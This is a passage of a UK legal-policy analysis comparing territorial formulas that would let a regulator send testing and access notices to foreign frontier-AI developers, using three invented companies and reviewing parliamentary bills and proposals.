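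MarketCo is a Texan company with no subsidiary, office or staff in the UK. British customers, including a hospital trust, buy its models through a cloud marketplace, which also runs the models.

OpenCo is a Chinese company that trains models on its own computers and publishes their weights on an American model-sharing site. It has no app and no British contracts, but British engineers have downloaded its earlier models, and a water company runs one of them.

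| Does the statute cover the developer before release? | LabCo | MarketCo | OpenCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence formula | Yes, because of the London subsidiary | No | No |
| User formula | Yes | Yes, through the marketplace | Doubtful |
| Supply formula | Yes, if it plans a UK launch | Yes, if it plans to offer the model to UK customers | Doubtful |
| Harm formula | Yes, if the regulator has grounds | Yes, if the regulator has grounds | Yes, if the regulator has grounds |
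| Operator formula | Yes, because of the power company | No, because the marketplace is the direct supplier | Probably not |

The formula determines only whether the regulator can send a notice. Who receives it, what that company could produce and which penalty would be effective depend on the developer. These are the same under every formula that covers that developer.

| | LabCo | MarketCo | OpenCo |
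|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice | The Californian parent | The Texan company | The Chinese company |
| What it could produce | Its test results, and a login to a version without refusals | The same | The same, if it chose to |
| Who else has something useful | The London subsidiary, which holds its own test results | The marketplace, which may receive the finished model shortly before launch | Probably nobody until publication |
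| Sanction most likely to work | A fine, collected if necessary from what British customers owe it | An order forbidding the marketplace to sell its models in Britain | None that would cost it much |

### Where the formulas disagree

Under the presence formula, LabCo would have to answer a notice and MarketCo would not, even if they had the same number of British customers. LabCo's result also depends on the words "or another company in its group". Without them, the Act would cover the London subsidiary but not the parent, which has no British office. The regulator would then get the eight researchers' results but no login.

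The user and supply formulas give the same answers in the table, but they can give different answers if LabCo changes its plans. Suppose LabCo decides in May to keep the new model for its own research. Under the supply formula, the link with the UK disappears halfway through the testing, unless the Act fixes the link on the day the regulator sends the notice. Even then, LabCo could avoid the next notice by making the same decision earlier. The user formula still works, because LabCo's existing chatbot has British users.

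MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment" among their ten gaps, and the supply formula would not cover a model that its developer never meant to sell. But it would cover a new company without any products, which the user formula misses.

OpenCo is hard to place under either formula. It provides something when it uploads a file, but it may not know how many people in Britain use it. If a British software firm downloaded the model once and used it to serve 50,000 customers, a court would have to decide whether they were OpenCo's users or the firm's. Under the supply formula, a judge might infer that OpenCo intends to supply Britain because it expects people everywhere to download its model, or might look for something aimed at Britain in particular. Parliament could settle the point by adding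 "or to publish it where people in the United Kingdom can obtain it", which would cover nearly everyone who puts a frontier model on the open internet.

Only the harm formula clearly covers OpenCo, but it is partly circular. The regulator must have grounds to believe a model is dangerous before it can demand the test that would show whether it is. Parliament could let the regulator presume danger above a set amount of training computation, as the EU does for systemic risk. The regulator could also rely on tests of the developer's previous model. If AISI tested OpenCo's last public weights and found that they nearly gave useful help with a pathogen, the regulator would have reasonable grounds to worry about a successor trained with five times the computation. It would have no such evidence about a company's first model.

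Under the operator formula, whether a developer is covered depends on how its customer bought the model. LabCo would not be covered if the power company bought the same model from a marketplace. Changing "directly" to "directly or indirectly" would bring in MarketCo, but the marketplace has the customer list, so MarketCo may not know that a hospital trust uses its model. It would be unfair to penalise MarketCo for missing a duty it had no way of knowing about, so the regulator would have to tell it first. Even the wider wording might not cover OpenCo, since it is unclear whether anyone "supplies" a water company that downloads a public file.

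### What people have proposed

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, has a detailed clause on territory. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted* that the government would not support it, though ministers left room for narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

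Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits an offence only if the relevant activity takes place in the UK, meaning a "substantial part" of the technical or organisational work is done there. A company abroad also counts as acting in the UK if it directs, controls or materially influences the work done there. A court could look at who funds the project, who can end it and who allocates staff and computing. Activity wholly outside the UK is exempt.

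This version of the presence formula depends on the work done in Britain, not on premises there, so a sales office would not count. LabCo's parent directs the eight researchers, so the bill could cover it if their testing were a substantial part of developing the model. That is doubtful if several hundred engineers in California did the rest. Neither MarketCo nor OpenCo does any work in Britain, so the offences would not apply to either.

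The same draft contains a power much like an access notice. An inspector could require a company to open any AI system to government testers, give them technical help and let them work unobserved. The power would apply to companies with monitoring duties under the bill, or where ministers had reasonable grounds to suspect someone of developing superintelligence or automating AI research. Refusing without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison. But because refusal is an offence, the territorial clause would probably protect a company that refused in California to open a model that nobody had worked on in Britain. ControlAI relies mainly on diplomacy to address foreign development, as the bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban.

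In a separate brief, ControlAI proposed making AISI a regulator that licenses developers of models above certain computing thresholds. A licence to train such models in Britain would work like the presence formula, while a licence to sell them there would be closer to the supply formula.

The harm formula has academic support. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. The wording resembles a competition law test for agreements made abroad, which requires an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable" effect. Leaving out "immediate" makes sense for AI, because it would be hard to show that a model still on its developer's servers has an immediate effect.

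Caputo and colleagues meant the clause as a backstop. They wanted Britain to accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and to keep a power to act directly in emergencies. They recommended offering developers like OpenCo free evaluations and safety certificates. Such a company could easily ignore a notice, but it might accept that offer if it wants businesses to trust its weights.

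The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to the operator formula because it includes a power to designate critical suppliers and a clause on AI agents. Baroness Kidron's amendment on AI products, listed by UK Parliament, was nearer to the user formula because the Bill's rules on digital services apply to companies that offer those services in the UK.

Lord Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* shows the difficulty of a duty that doesn't specify a link to the UK. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring "any person involved in training AI" to tell a new AI Authority what third-party data they had used. Read literally, that phrase covers all three invented developers, since they all train AI. A judge who applied the presumption against reach abroad might decide it covered none of them, since even LabCo's London staff only test models. The regulations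 could specify a link, within whatever reach the Act allowed.

Other proposals are less specific about territory. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain. Marketplaces and cloud hosts could then receive notices too, but the law would still need to specify what link to the UK brings those based abroad within its reach. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow bill that is as consistent as possible with American and European rules. Consistency with the European rules points to the supply formula, because the EU's duties apply to developers that put a general-purpose model on its market.

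In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov opposes extending British copyright rules to training abroad when people in the UK can use the resulting model. The argument also has some force against the user and supply formulas, which both use British customers as a reason to regulate work done elsewhere. But an access notice would require a Californian company to give testers access without controlling how it trains its model in California, as a copyright rule would.

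### Three additions to the statute

Express words about recipients abroad would help most with LabCo under the presence formula. Without them, LabCo's parent could argue, as KBR, Inc did, that the power did not reach companies abroad. One sentence in the Act could answer this: "A notice may require a person outside the United Kingdom to provide information, or access to a model, wherever the information or model is held." The sentence should mention access separately, in case a court treats testing as an inspection. The harm formula already includes "wherever anyone holds it", but that phrase describes the model, so the Act should still say that the recipient may be abroad. These words would save years of argument with LabCo or MarketCo but would give the regulator no new way to punish OpenCo.

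A duty to nominate a representative would make the most difference for MarketCo, which has nobody in Britain to accept a notice. Parliament could ban marketplaces from selling a frontier model unless its developer had a representative, which they could check on a public register in a few minutes. LabCo could nominate its own subsidiary, but OpenCo would probably not nominate anyone.

The duty to appoint someone in Britain fits badly with the harm formula. A company that had never sold anything there would have to make an appointment because its model might be dangerous, and it would need another in every other country that passed the same law.

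The Act could also let the regulator send a back-up notice to any host doing business in the UK if the developer missed the deadline. LabCo's host could probably reveal only how much computing LabCo had used and when. MarketCo's marketplace could provide more. Suppose MarketCo refuses to cooperate on 15 April and delivers the finished model to the marketplace on 25 May, for launch on 10 June. If American law and the marketplace's systems allowed it, the testers might get 16 days with the ordinary version. With MarketCo's cooperation, they could have had eight weeks and a version that doesn't refuse requests. OpenCo rents no computers, and the sharing site would probably receive OpenCo's files too late to help.

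Sobel proposed going further with hosts. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, from ControlAI, sets out a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an AI emergency. An order to a data centre in Slough would not affect LabCo's machines in Virginia. Shutting down a model would also not reveal what it could do.

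### Covering more developers than the state can punish

On paper, the presence and operator formulas each cover one of the three developers. The user and supply formulas each cover two, and whether they also cover OpenCo is open to argument. The harm formula covers all three if the regulator has the evidence it needs. But the regulator has a sanction that is likely to work only against LabCo and MarketCo. Moving from the user formula to the harm formula therefore adds OpenCo, the developer that can most easily ignore a notice.

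That might still be worth doing. OpenCo could open a London office in two years, and unpaid penalties would then matter to it. A formal refusal might also persuade ministers to keep its models out of water treatment works. However, ministers could do that by giving orders to British operators, without binding OpenCo.

If a Chinese competitor left its notices unanswered, LabCo's lawyers would also ask why their client should delay a launch for testing under the same law. Ofcom already has trouble getting small foreign websites to answer its notices. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with a handful of well-known companies, so each refusal would attract attention.

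The harm formula is also the hardest to defend to other governments. Suppose China passed the same law and demanded that a London laboratory with no Chinese customers let Chinese officials test its unreleased model, because the model might help someone attack a Chinese power station. The British government would almost certainly tell the laboratory to refuse. It would have less reason to object to a Chinese law covering models the laboratory sold in China. The user and supply formulas depend on a company's choice to do business in a country, which most governments accept as a reason for regulating it.

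The government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to establish common international standards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement could make the harm formula less provocative if governments consented in advance to tests of each other's most dangerous models. Without an agreement, the formula is easiest to justify as the emergency power that Caputo and colleagues described.

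For ordinary notices, Parliament could combine the user and supply formulas: "This Part applies to a developer that has a significant number of users in the United Kingdom, or that intends to supply the model there." LabCo would be covered even if it kept a model for its own research, and a new company would be covered before its first British launch. MarketCo would be covered even if it stayed out of London. OpenCo would probably not be covered, so AISI could test its weights only after OpenCo had published them.
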